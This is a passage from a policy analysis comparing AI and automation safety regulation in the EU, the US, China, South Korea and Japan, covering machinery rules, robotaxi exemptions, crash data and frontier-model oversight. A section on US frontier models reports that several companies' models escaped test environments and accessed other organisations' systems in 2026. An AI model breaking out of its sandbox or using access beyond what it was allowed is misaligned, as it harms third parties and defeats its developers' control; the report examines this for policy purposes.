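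The blueprint recommends simplified rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted finance, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that Snabe also wants faster certification. Faster certification could come from more assessors and better tests, which would lower costs without weakening protection, or from fewer checks. The blueprint also presents Europe's focus on safety as a competitive strength. The Commission is still reviewing the recommendations, so they haven't changed any rules yet.

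Snabe is also chairman of Siemens, a German company that makes industrial automation. Siemens could profit from the simpler rules he recommends, though that doesn't make his advice wrong. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* links Siemens to the weakening of the AI Act and notes that the Commission hasn't published its assessment of his conflicts of interest.

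### Applying the three tests

The machinery change has a clear economic motive but no clear sovereignty motive. The Omnibus cites innovation, more efficient machines and simpler rules as reasons for it, and none of its 47 recitals mentions dependence on foreign suppliers. Merz spoke of competitiveness. The November blueprint expresses a sovereignty motive, but it came too late to explain a law from July.

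The form of the relief also fits a sovereignty motive poorly. It applies to every machine sold in the EU, so it helps Chinese robot makers as much as German ones. A government worried about foreign robots would more likely have kept the checks on imports. Cheaper compliance could still support production in Europe by helping European factories that buy robots, wherever the robots are made.

German industry's complaints resemble the thin margin in the motor example more than the effect of cheap automation. At the Hannover Messe, the head of the Federation of German Industries warned that costs in Germany were too high for its companies to compete. The fall in German robot installations in 2025 also suggests that automation had not recently made production there viable.

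On the second test, lifts are a good comparison because a lift door and a forklift can both crush someone if a sensor fails to detect them. The law now protects people slightly less from machinery than from lifts, because the AI duties for machinery depend on the Commission acting in time. The Commission may also relax the AI Act for lifts and other products on the first list, but only where their own laws already offer equivalent protection, and machinery left the list before its equivalent rules existed. If the Commission fully transfers the duties by August 2028, most of this difference will disappear.

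Nobody can yet say whether the change has made machines more dangerous. The high-risk duties for products had not begun when lawmakers changed the rules for machinery, so no workplace has lost a safeguard that was already in force. The earliest useful comparison would cover machines first sold from August 2027, when the original duties would have applied. Reports of serious incidents would have supplied much of the evidence, but the Omnibus also postponed the duty to file them. Until 2028, researchers will have to rely on national accident records, which will help only if they show whether an AI safety component was involved.

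## The United States: driverless vehicles and frontier models

American driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads, and their operators have to report crashes. This makes them one of the few kinds of deployed AI whose danger researchers can measure. Europe's AI rules for machinery have no injury record yet. Frontier models have no comparable record either, although several of them broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. American officials have defended light rules for both driverless taxis and frontier models by citing competition with China.

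### How federal vehicle standards work

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for new vehicles but doesn't approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall. The standards cover hardware such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but none of them tests how well a car's software drives.

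A company can therefore add driverless software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without an exemption from NHTSA. Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same owner as Google, built its business this way. A car without a steering wheel does need an exemption, because many of the standards assume a human driver and it can't meet them all. States decide whether either kind of car may carry passengers on their roads.

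NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out four grounds for a commercial exemption:

- Obeying the standard would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship.
- The exemption would help to develop a safety feature at least as good as the standard.
- It would help to develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- The vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that complies.

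Makers of driverless vehicles have usually relied on the last three. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. As written, most of these exemptions resemble the one OSHA gave Nucor's steel mill, allowing it to replace a lock with an equally effective safeguard.

### The 2025 framework and the Zoox exemption

When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025, he said the United States was in a race with China to out-innovate. One aim of the framework was to speed up exemptions. General Motors had applied for one in 2022 to run a vehicle without a steering wheel, and abandoned the vehicle in 2024 while still waiting for a decision.

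NHTSA used to set one list of conditions for an exempt vehicle's whole life, so it had to anticipate how the software might develop. Since June 2025, it has assessed what the vehicle can currently do and issued an "operational authorization" with matching limits, which it can change later. If a safety problem appears, NHTSA can tighten the limits without reopening the exemption. But members of the public comment on the original application, when the service may be small and slow, and the agency's notice does not mention further public comment before NHTSA allows the service to expand.

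In July 2026 NHTSA approved an exemption for Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. In that announcement, NHTSA describes the conditions only as an "enhanced, adaptable oversight structure". An accompanying rule lets manufacturers apply to exempt vehicles they have already built.

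Zoox's exemption from the hardware rules may give NHTSA more control over Zoox than it has over Waymo. NHTSA can limit where and how Zoox's vehicles operate as a condition of the exemption. Waymo uses ordinary cars that need no exemption, so NHTSA can't impose conditions on them in this way.

That supervision may not last, because NHTSA is rewriting the hardware standards so that vehicles without human controls can comply. For example, it has proposed dropping the wiper and defroster requirements for these vehicles, since they have no human driver who needs to see through the windscreen. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes. In March 2026, the agency also began work on the first performance standards for automated driving, and it is funding a three-year, $5 million industry consortium to help. If the hardware changes take effect before the performance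 standards, companies could sell cars without steering wheels that are subject to neither an exemption's conditions nor a federal standard for how they drive.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argues that the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. NHTSA plans binding standards, but its tests must be objective and repeatable, and such tests are much harder to write for driving in traffic than for brakes.

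The United States and China have cooperated on safety despite the race between them. In June 2026 both countries, along with Japan and European countries, voted for a global regulation on driverless vehicles. The draft that NHTSA had sought comments on would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it in use. The regulation does not bind companies in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it into American law.

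### Crash reporting

NHTSA kept its most important source of evidence, a requirement in place since 2021 that companies report crashes involving driverless systems and certain driver-assistance systems. Before that, it often learned of such crashes from the news. The 2025 framework narrowed the requirement by dropping some types of crash that rarely led to further inquiry, duplicate reports from several companies, and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. NHTSA is now preparing a rule to make the requirement part of its permanent regulations.

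From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies about their reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

NHTSA's crash counts don't show whether driverless cars are dangerous, because the agency gives no mileage alongside them. If a fleet halves its crash rate while driving four times as far, it reports twice as many crashes. The counts also include crashes in which a human driver hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA narrowed its definition of a reportable crash in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date could partly reflect the change.

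### Driverless and human crash rates

Waymo's researchers have made the most detailed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers used police records from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance, and adjusted the estimate for where Waymo's cars drive.

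Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The 85% figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. Even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

Insurance claims support this result. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo had an interest in the outcome of both studies, but outsiders can check its crashes against the reports that NHTSA publishes.

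Abdel-Aty and Ding, of the University of Central Florida, found in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study compared the circumstances of crashes and had no mileage data, so it is weaker evidence on the overall crash rate. It also included cars with driver assistance, which still need a human driver.

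None of this establishes how deadly driverless vehicles are. US crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study. If Zoox ran 2,500 robotaxis for 40,000 miles each in a year, they would cover 100 million miles, and about one person would die at the national rate. Even if the vehicles were twice as deadly as human drivers, one year would probably bring too few deaths to show it, although injuries might.

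Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers even without a federal driving standard. It is weak evidence about Zoox's safety, because Zoox has different software, an unusual vehicle and much less experience. Zoox recalled its software twice in May 2025, after crashes in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Crash rates also miss some dangers. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient may die without any collision. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that on 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA threatened enforcement in its letter but set no standard, and it announced the Zoox exemption three weeks later. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require a hotline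 that responds within 30 seconds and let officials order robotaxis out of an area within two minutes.

### Congress and state rules

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create a federal framework for driverless passenger cars and stop states and cities from banning them. The House committee in charge of a large transport bill left the act out of that bill, and the Eno Center for Transportation thinks the act is unlikely to pass in the current session. The transport bill does cover driverless trucks. It would require manufacturers to document their own case that the trucks are safe, and let a federal agency override stricter state laws.

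In a July 2026 letter, Duffy asked Congress to lift the limits on exempt vehicles and create a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. Together, these measures could allow many more vehicles while improving the evidence about them. Lifting the limits alone would remove a safeguard that restricts how many people an untested design can hurt.

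### The ban on Chinese connected vehicles

Congress is much stricter about Chinese cars. On 2 December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of internet-connected vehicles linked to China. According to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), the latest House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would ban vehicles and software from 2027 and connectivity hardware from 2030. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 already restricts some of this technology.

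The bill had passed neither chamber by 4 December (IANS 2026, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*). The House was due to vote in the week of 7 December, and the bill would need a two-thirds majority there (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). Its prospects had improved since July, when Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the responsible Senate committee, said that it needed substantial revision (Li 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). President Trump, who would have to sign it, has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States.

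The sponsors justify the ban on grounds of jobs and espionage. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices" and promises to protect American manufacturing. Neither reason concerns how often the cars crash. The ban would keep out a Chinese robotaxi even if it had an excellent safety record and was safer than an American one that could apply for an exemption.

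The ban and the exemptions address different dangers, even though the difference in treatment looks like favouritism. A foreign government might be able to spy through a Chinese car or disable thousands of them at once, and a good crash record doesn't rule that out. The difference shows that Congress values a domestic car industry highly, but not that regulators accept more crashes from American cars.

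A ban could reduce the pressure to relax safety rules. In the motor example with an automated cost of 90, barring the cheapest imports would raise the price buyers pay from 100 to 110. Home plants could then afford more safeguards, and strictness would rise from 0.20 to about 0.40. American carmakers protected from Chinese competition would also have a weaker case for lenient treatment, although they might still ask for it.

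### Applying the three tests to driverless vehicles

Officials gave strategic reasons for the vehicle policy. Duffy tied the framework to the race with China, and NHTSA said its old rules had discouraged companies from doing research or manufacturing in the United States.

Oversight of driverless cars is probably no weaker than oversight of comparable goods. They are excused from some hardware rules, but they are subject to a crash-reporting requirement that ordinary cars aren't. One of the 2025 changes also removed a disadvantage for American producers by extending NHTSA's exemptions for research and demonstrations, previously limited to imported vehicles, to American-built ones. By the end of 2025, NHTSA had approved more than 460 imported driverless vehicles under these exemptions.

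The clearest weakness is that driverless systems face no federal equivalent of the test human drivers must pass. But that gap existed long before Duffy's framework, and some states partly fill it, as California does by requiring permits.

The available crash evidence suggests less danger, at least for Waymo. There is no good evidence yet on exempt vehicles, and the trouble with emergency crews is a reason for concern. On balance, US policy looks more like an effort to remove obstacles to a promising technology than a decision to accept extra injuries for strategic reasons. That assessment could change if NHTSA stopped requiring exemptions before it had performance standards, or if Congress lifted the limits without requiring better data.

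### The 2026 break-ins and the White House accord

The government has much less control over frontier models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

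The White House had already retreated from mandatory checks. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that imposed duties on AI developers. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on reviews of new models after David Sacks, an adviser, reportedly warned that even voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. Trump said the country was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (blog analysis, *artificial intelligence policy*, 2026). In June he signed a version that set up a voluntary review before release (PPC Land 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

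After the break-ins, the administration again chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
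- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees repairs

These are sensible safeguards, and the outside audit goes further than some laws. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties, and none of its four layers requires a company to report its failures to the government or the public. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

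Self-regulation seems to have helped in the nuclear industry, but insurers and a federal regulator back up that industry's own inspectors. An AI company that ignores its auditor risks mainly its reputation. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the accord's second layer could fail in the same way, which would leave much depending on the board.

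### Attempts at a federal law

Senate negotiators were drafting a much stricter bill. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026). By the day of the accord, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

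The November elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). But the president prefers light rules and could veto a bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, hopes the threat of a veto will produce a modest law.

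A mandatory review before release would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 break-ins. The models got out during tests, some of which companies run before release to learn whether a model is dangerous. Preventing such accidents would take rules for test environments, such as requiring companies to check that a model cannot reach the internet. Mandatory incident reports would also help, because companies could learn from each other's mistakes.

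### State laws and the federal effort to override them

Some states already require what the accord leaves voluntary. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

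The penalties are small relative to revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and the law covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and at most 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The duty to publish a framework may matter more, since investors, customers and courts can hold a company to it.

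The administration wants to stop states from writing such rules. In December 2025, it issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country is in a race with adversaries and that AI companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation" to win. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Congress can override state laws, and a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would do so for state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

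Companies can fairly complain if they must send different reports about one incident to several states, and a federal override need not weaken oversight. The Senate draft would have replaced state laws with a federal power to block models, which none of these three laws contains. But if the federal government overrides the state laws and offers only the accord in return, promises will replace legal deadlines and fines.

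### Applying the three tests to frontier models

The evidence of a strategic motive is stronger for frontier models than for cars. The White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), treats "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The December 2025 order and Trump's remark in May 2026 both linked lighter oversight to beating rivals. But the motive is more about dominance than independence. The leading American companies already build their models at home, so lighter rules aren't needed to bring production back, and cheap automation does little to explain those rules.

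Frontier models don't need federal approval before release, but neither does ordinary software. Their oversight looks weaker next to that of driverless cars, which is a more revealing comparison. If a robotaxi injures someone, its operator must report the crash to a federal agency that can order a recall. No equivalent federal duty covers an AI developer whose model breaks into another company's computers. The administration also accepts binding rules for AI harms with less strategic importance. In its *National Policy Framework for AI*, the White House (2026) asks Congress to require measures that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use.

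This is better evidence of tolerance than anything in the vehicle rules, but it isn't conclusive. NHTSA has had decades to develop its powers, while Congress has yet to create a regulator for frontier models. Political deadlock and company lobbying could explain the difference just as well as strategy.

The break-ins show that the danger is real, but they don't show that federal leniency caused it, because they happened before the accord and when California's reporting law was already in force. Judging the effect of leniency would require comparing the number of incidents relative to the amount of testing under voluntary and mandatory rules. Companies disclose incidents but rarely how many tests they ran, so a rise in reported break-ins could mean more dangerous models, more testing or more honest reporting. The state laws may provide better incident counts from 2027, unless the federal government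 overrides them first.

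## China, South Korea and Japan: subsidised robots and AI rules

China has tightened its rules on self-driving cars, while American officials have cited the race with China to defend light AI rules. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April 2026 after a single fleet broke down, and it has since adopted binding safety standards for self-driving cars. If economic sovereignty made governments tolerate danger, oversight should be especially weak in East Asia, because Chinese cities subsidise factories' robot purchases, South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, and Japan is spending heavily on AI to run robots.

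### China's "AI Plus" policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to put AI into nearly every part of the economy. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets an adoption target of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Smart devices include phones and watches as well as cars and robots, and the plan doesn't explain how to measure adoption, so China might meet the target mostly with phones.

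The plan promises more public money and government purchasing. It also calls for risk monitoring, emergency response and an "inclusive and prudent" approach that varies by type of AI. The phrase "fault tolerance" probably means sparing people blame for failed pilot projects, not excusing machines that hurt someone, because it appears next to "trial-and-error" in a passage about developing new applications. The plan calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, but it doesn't connect lighter safety rules with dependence on foreign suppliers.

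### Driver assistance before the rules

Driving automation is an example of how China treats AI that is already in wide use. Engineers sort it into levels. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its permitted area.

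Chinese carmakers promoted Level 2 systems as "smart driving", even on cars costing less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. By 2026, 70% of new passenger cars had such a system, and more than 30% could also follow a navigation route. Most new cars had the technology before the first binding standard took effect. Li's state newspaper article, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026), describes the standard as filling a "regulatory gap".

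Regulators had noticed the gap before it drew much attention outside the industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began work on the standard in 2024, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports. In February 2025 it and the market regulator issued a notice tightening supervision of approvals, recalls and software updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. In explaining the notice, officials called the car industry the economy's "ballast" and smart cars its strategic direction, and used the industry's importance as a reason to supervise it more closely.

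### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on, according to Caixin (2025). Near roadworks, the car alerted the driver to take control, and shortly afterwards it hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h. All three students in the car died.

At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and react must get the warning almost 100 metres before the barrier. Level 2 rules make the driver responsible throughout, but drivers learn to stop watching when a system works well for hours.

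The authorities reacted quickly. Over a holiday weekend in early April, drivers in three provinces saw expressway signs that banned driver assistance or urged caution, according to Insurance Journal's *China Calls for Smart Driving Vigilance After Fatal Crash* (2025). On 16 April the industry ministry summoned about 60 representatives of car companies and told them not to call Level 2 systems "autonomous driving", and to rigorously test and get official approval for software updates, as Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) reports. That August, regulators proposed banning companies from sending drivers poorly tested software or using updates to hide defects.

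The crash probably sped up work on new rules that was already under way and made it harder for carmakers to resist. newmobility.news' *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving* (2025) describes a battery fire standard from 14 April as a direct response to the crash, but officials can hardly have drafted a technical standard in 16 days.

Xiaomi also lost customers. SU7 orders fell by 55% in April, to about 36,000, according to a Deutsche Bank note cited by Fortune (2025). The bank listed the crash as only one of several reasons for the drop, and buyers were also angry about allegedly false advertising. The car still sold well, with more than 240,000 delivered in 2025 (Caixin, 2026), although some of those buyers had ordered before the crash.

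The public has learned much less about the cause. *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025) reports that the victims' families were still waiting for answers in April 2025. No official finding appears to be public. Xiaomi said in February 2026 that carmakers generally can't disclose accident details without regulators' approval (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Sealing a wrecked car protects the evidence, but if the findings stay secret after the investigation, outside researchers can't check them and rival carmakers may repeat the mistake.

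In a second fatal SU7 crash, in Chengdu that October, the car was travelling at 167 km/h and caught fire, and a power failure disabled its door releases. An official report held the driver, whom police suspected of being drunk, fully responsible. Regulators still moved to correct the design. A week after the report, they approved new vehicle standards, and cars will need mechanical door handles from 2027, according to Caixin (2026).

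### The binding standards of 2026

The Level 2 standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires track tests, road tests, data recording and user training. An April 2026 draft, described in Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, would also require cars to check continuously that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The draft gave newly submitted models 13 months after the start date to comply, and already approved models 25 months. If the final text kept those periods, carmakers could sell some older designs until February 2029, almost four years after the Anhui crash.

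China's driver-assistance rules are stricter than Europe's on some points and laxer on others. China now requires developers of Level 2 systems to follow an international engineering standard for preventing dangerous faults, which the United Nations rule used in Europe doesn't mention, according to Validas, a company that sells help with such standards. But automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory in China only in 2028 (newmobility.news, *China mandates automatic emergency braking, four years after Europe*, 2026), while Chinese cars sold in Europe must already have it. Foreign rules improved the exported cars without guaranteeing Chinese buyers the same protection.

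A separate standard for Level 3 and 4 cars applies from July 2027. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified human driver, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026). *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that companies will have to run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, and manage risks for as long as the system is in use.

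Road trials alone can't prove that a car meets this benchmark. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres and a new system is ten times as deadly. A trial of one million kilometres would still have a 90% chance of ending without a death. The standard's value will therefore depend on how realistic the simulations are and on what regulators do with crash data after the cars go on sale.

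Enforcement is harder to judge than the written rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list whose compiler used language models, records a one-year national campaign that began in August 2026. Inspectors are to check whether companies have tested these functions properly, advertise them honestly and keep the logs needed to investigate crashes. In September, the Supreme People's Court told judges they could order companies to hand over complete driving data. These measures address the right weaknesses, but to tell whether they work, outsiders would need to know the number of inspections, failures and penalties.

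### The Wuhan robotaxi outage

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Local police suspected a system fault. This was a small-scale case of the danger in the motor example, where many machines with the same software fail together.

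China's government suspended new Level 4 permits nationwide and Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Other companies could keep running their existing cars but couldn't add any. The United States reacted more mildly to a similar event. Gioino notes that when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis blocking roads and emergency vehicles, Waymo updated its software but no federal regulation followed.

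Besides safety, fear of unrest may have contributed to the Chinese freeze. Regulators had already paused permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A government worried about unrest has reason to act quickly after a visible failure, even if it thinks the danger is small.

The strictness was also brief. Officials finished a safety review in late June and had resumed issuing permits by July, though neither they nor Baidu had published the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) reports that Shenzhen revised its law in May, during the freeze, to make city-wide robotaxi services possible. In October, Xpeng got permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint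 venture got a Level 3 test permit in Hefei, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). A policy designed to favour purely Chinese producers would probably have excluded Volkswagen.

Shanghai's government describes smart vehicles as a strategic industry in its 2025 development report, but its October 2026 testing rules are fairly demanding. Operators must send staff to a stalled driverless car within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per car or, with approval, one for every three cars. The one-to-three ratio is suited to cars breaking down separately. If 100 cars stalled together, 34 officers would each have about three to handle, and the company would need enough staff on the road to reach all of them.

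### Robots and the two meanings of safety

Some Chinese cities also regulate smaller robots in public places. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has rules on remote supervision, testing and crashes for driverless delivery and patrol vehicles, and Yantai has similar rules with speed limits. In July 2024, Shanghai industry groups issued an early set of voluntary guidelines for humanoid robots, asking makers to set up risk warnings and emergency plans.

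Humanoids need different tests from ordinary industrial robots. Cutting the power normally makes a robot arm safe, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. A useful standard would measure how fast the robot stops, how it falls, and whether it can sit or kneel before shutting down.

China strictly controls what chatbots may say, but this does little to prevent accidents, because a model that avoids politically forbidden topics can still steer a forklift into someone. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment before release. The translator of the AI Plus plan points out that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both protection from accidents and protection from deliberate harm. Anyone who counts Chinese "AI safety" rules in translation may therefore include censorship and cybersecurity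 rules along with those meant to prevent crashes.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's government announced in 2023 that it wanted a million robots in use by 2030, with more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment. The country's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers high-impact AI, the most capable models, and transparency about generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

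Under South Korea's AI Basic Law, high-impact AI includes systems in healthcare and nuclear safety, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The law's list also covers transport and hiring but doesn't name factory robots. Organisations using high-impact AI should assess the risks, keep people overseeing it and tell users when AI has made a decision, according to ERP Today's *South Korea’s AI Basic Law Takes Effect in 2026*.

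The largest fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $22,000, which is less than the average price of one industrial robot. Companies can be fined for defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, among other things (Cooley, 2026). A company that skips its risk assessment may therefore face a fine only if it also ignores an order to do one.

The science ministry will generally defer these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency. Deferring investigations may matter more than deferring fines, because the ministry could miss close calls that come before a death. Ordinary enforcement could begin in January 2027 at the earliest.

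Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to give companies time to prepare and has said that it puts industrial growth ahead of punishment. The ministry's own documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act's main oversight body was also renamed from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP sees as a shift from oversight towards growth. Still, start-ups have complained that the Act's language is vague, and it would be unfair to fine a company for misreading a duty that officials haven't yet explained.

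Other laws protect factory workers in the meantime. In November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box. Police investigated the site's managers for negligence. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act can also put senior managers on trial after such a death, which is a much greater threat than a fine under the AI rules.

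### Japan's reliance on guidance

Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and encourages voluntary action instead of imposing strict rules, according to the OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026). The law has no fines for companies that build or use unsafe AI. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" while keeping AI trustworthy.

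Japan's main reason is a shortage of people. Its working-age population is expected to shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades (Gioino, 2026). The July 2026 version of the Cabinet Office's plan presents AI as a way to deal with population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages (Cabinet Office, 2026). According to NDTV, the industry ministry also wants Japan to win 30% of the world market for "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) by 2040.

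Japan's government has commissioned a project worth 380 billion yen ($2.3 billion) this fiscal year and wants 10 million AI robots in operation by 2040, according to eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*. That is twice as many robots as the world's factories use now. To reach the target in 14 years, Japan would have to add about 700,000 robots a year, roughly 20 times as many as its factories installed in 2025. At the illustrative rate assumed earlier, one serious injury a year for every 20,000 robots, 10 million robots would seriously injure 500 people a year. The rate could well be higher for robots that lift frail patients.

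Japan relies on guidance for AI, but it has binding rules for industrial robots. It wrote them in 1983, two years after a robot killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant, although it was then the world's leading user of such robots. The rules required fences or similar protection. Since 2013, employers have been allowed to omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that the robot can't endanger workers.

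Japan has also been careful with driverless vehicles. In October 2023 a driverless cart in the town of Eiheiji bumped into a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for more than four months. Investigators blamed the camera system, which had been trained on too few images of bicycles, a finding other developers could use.

### Comparing the three countries

| Country | Public support | Binding duties | Penalties | Response to a known accident |
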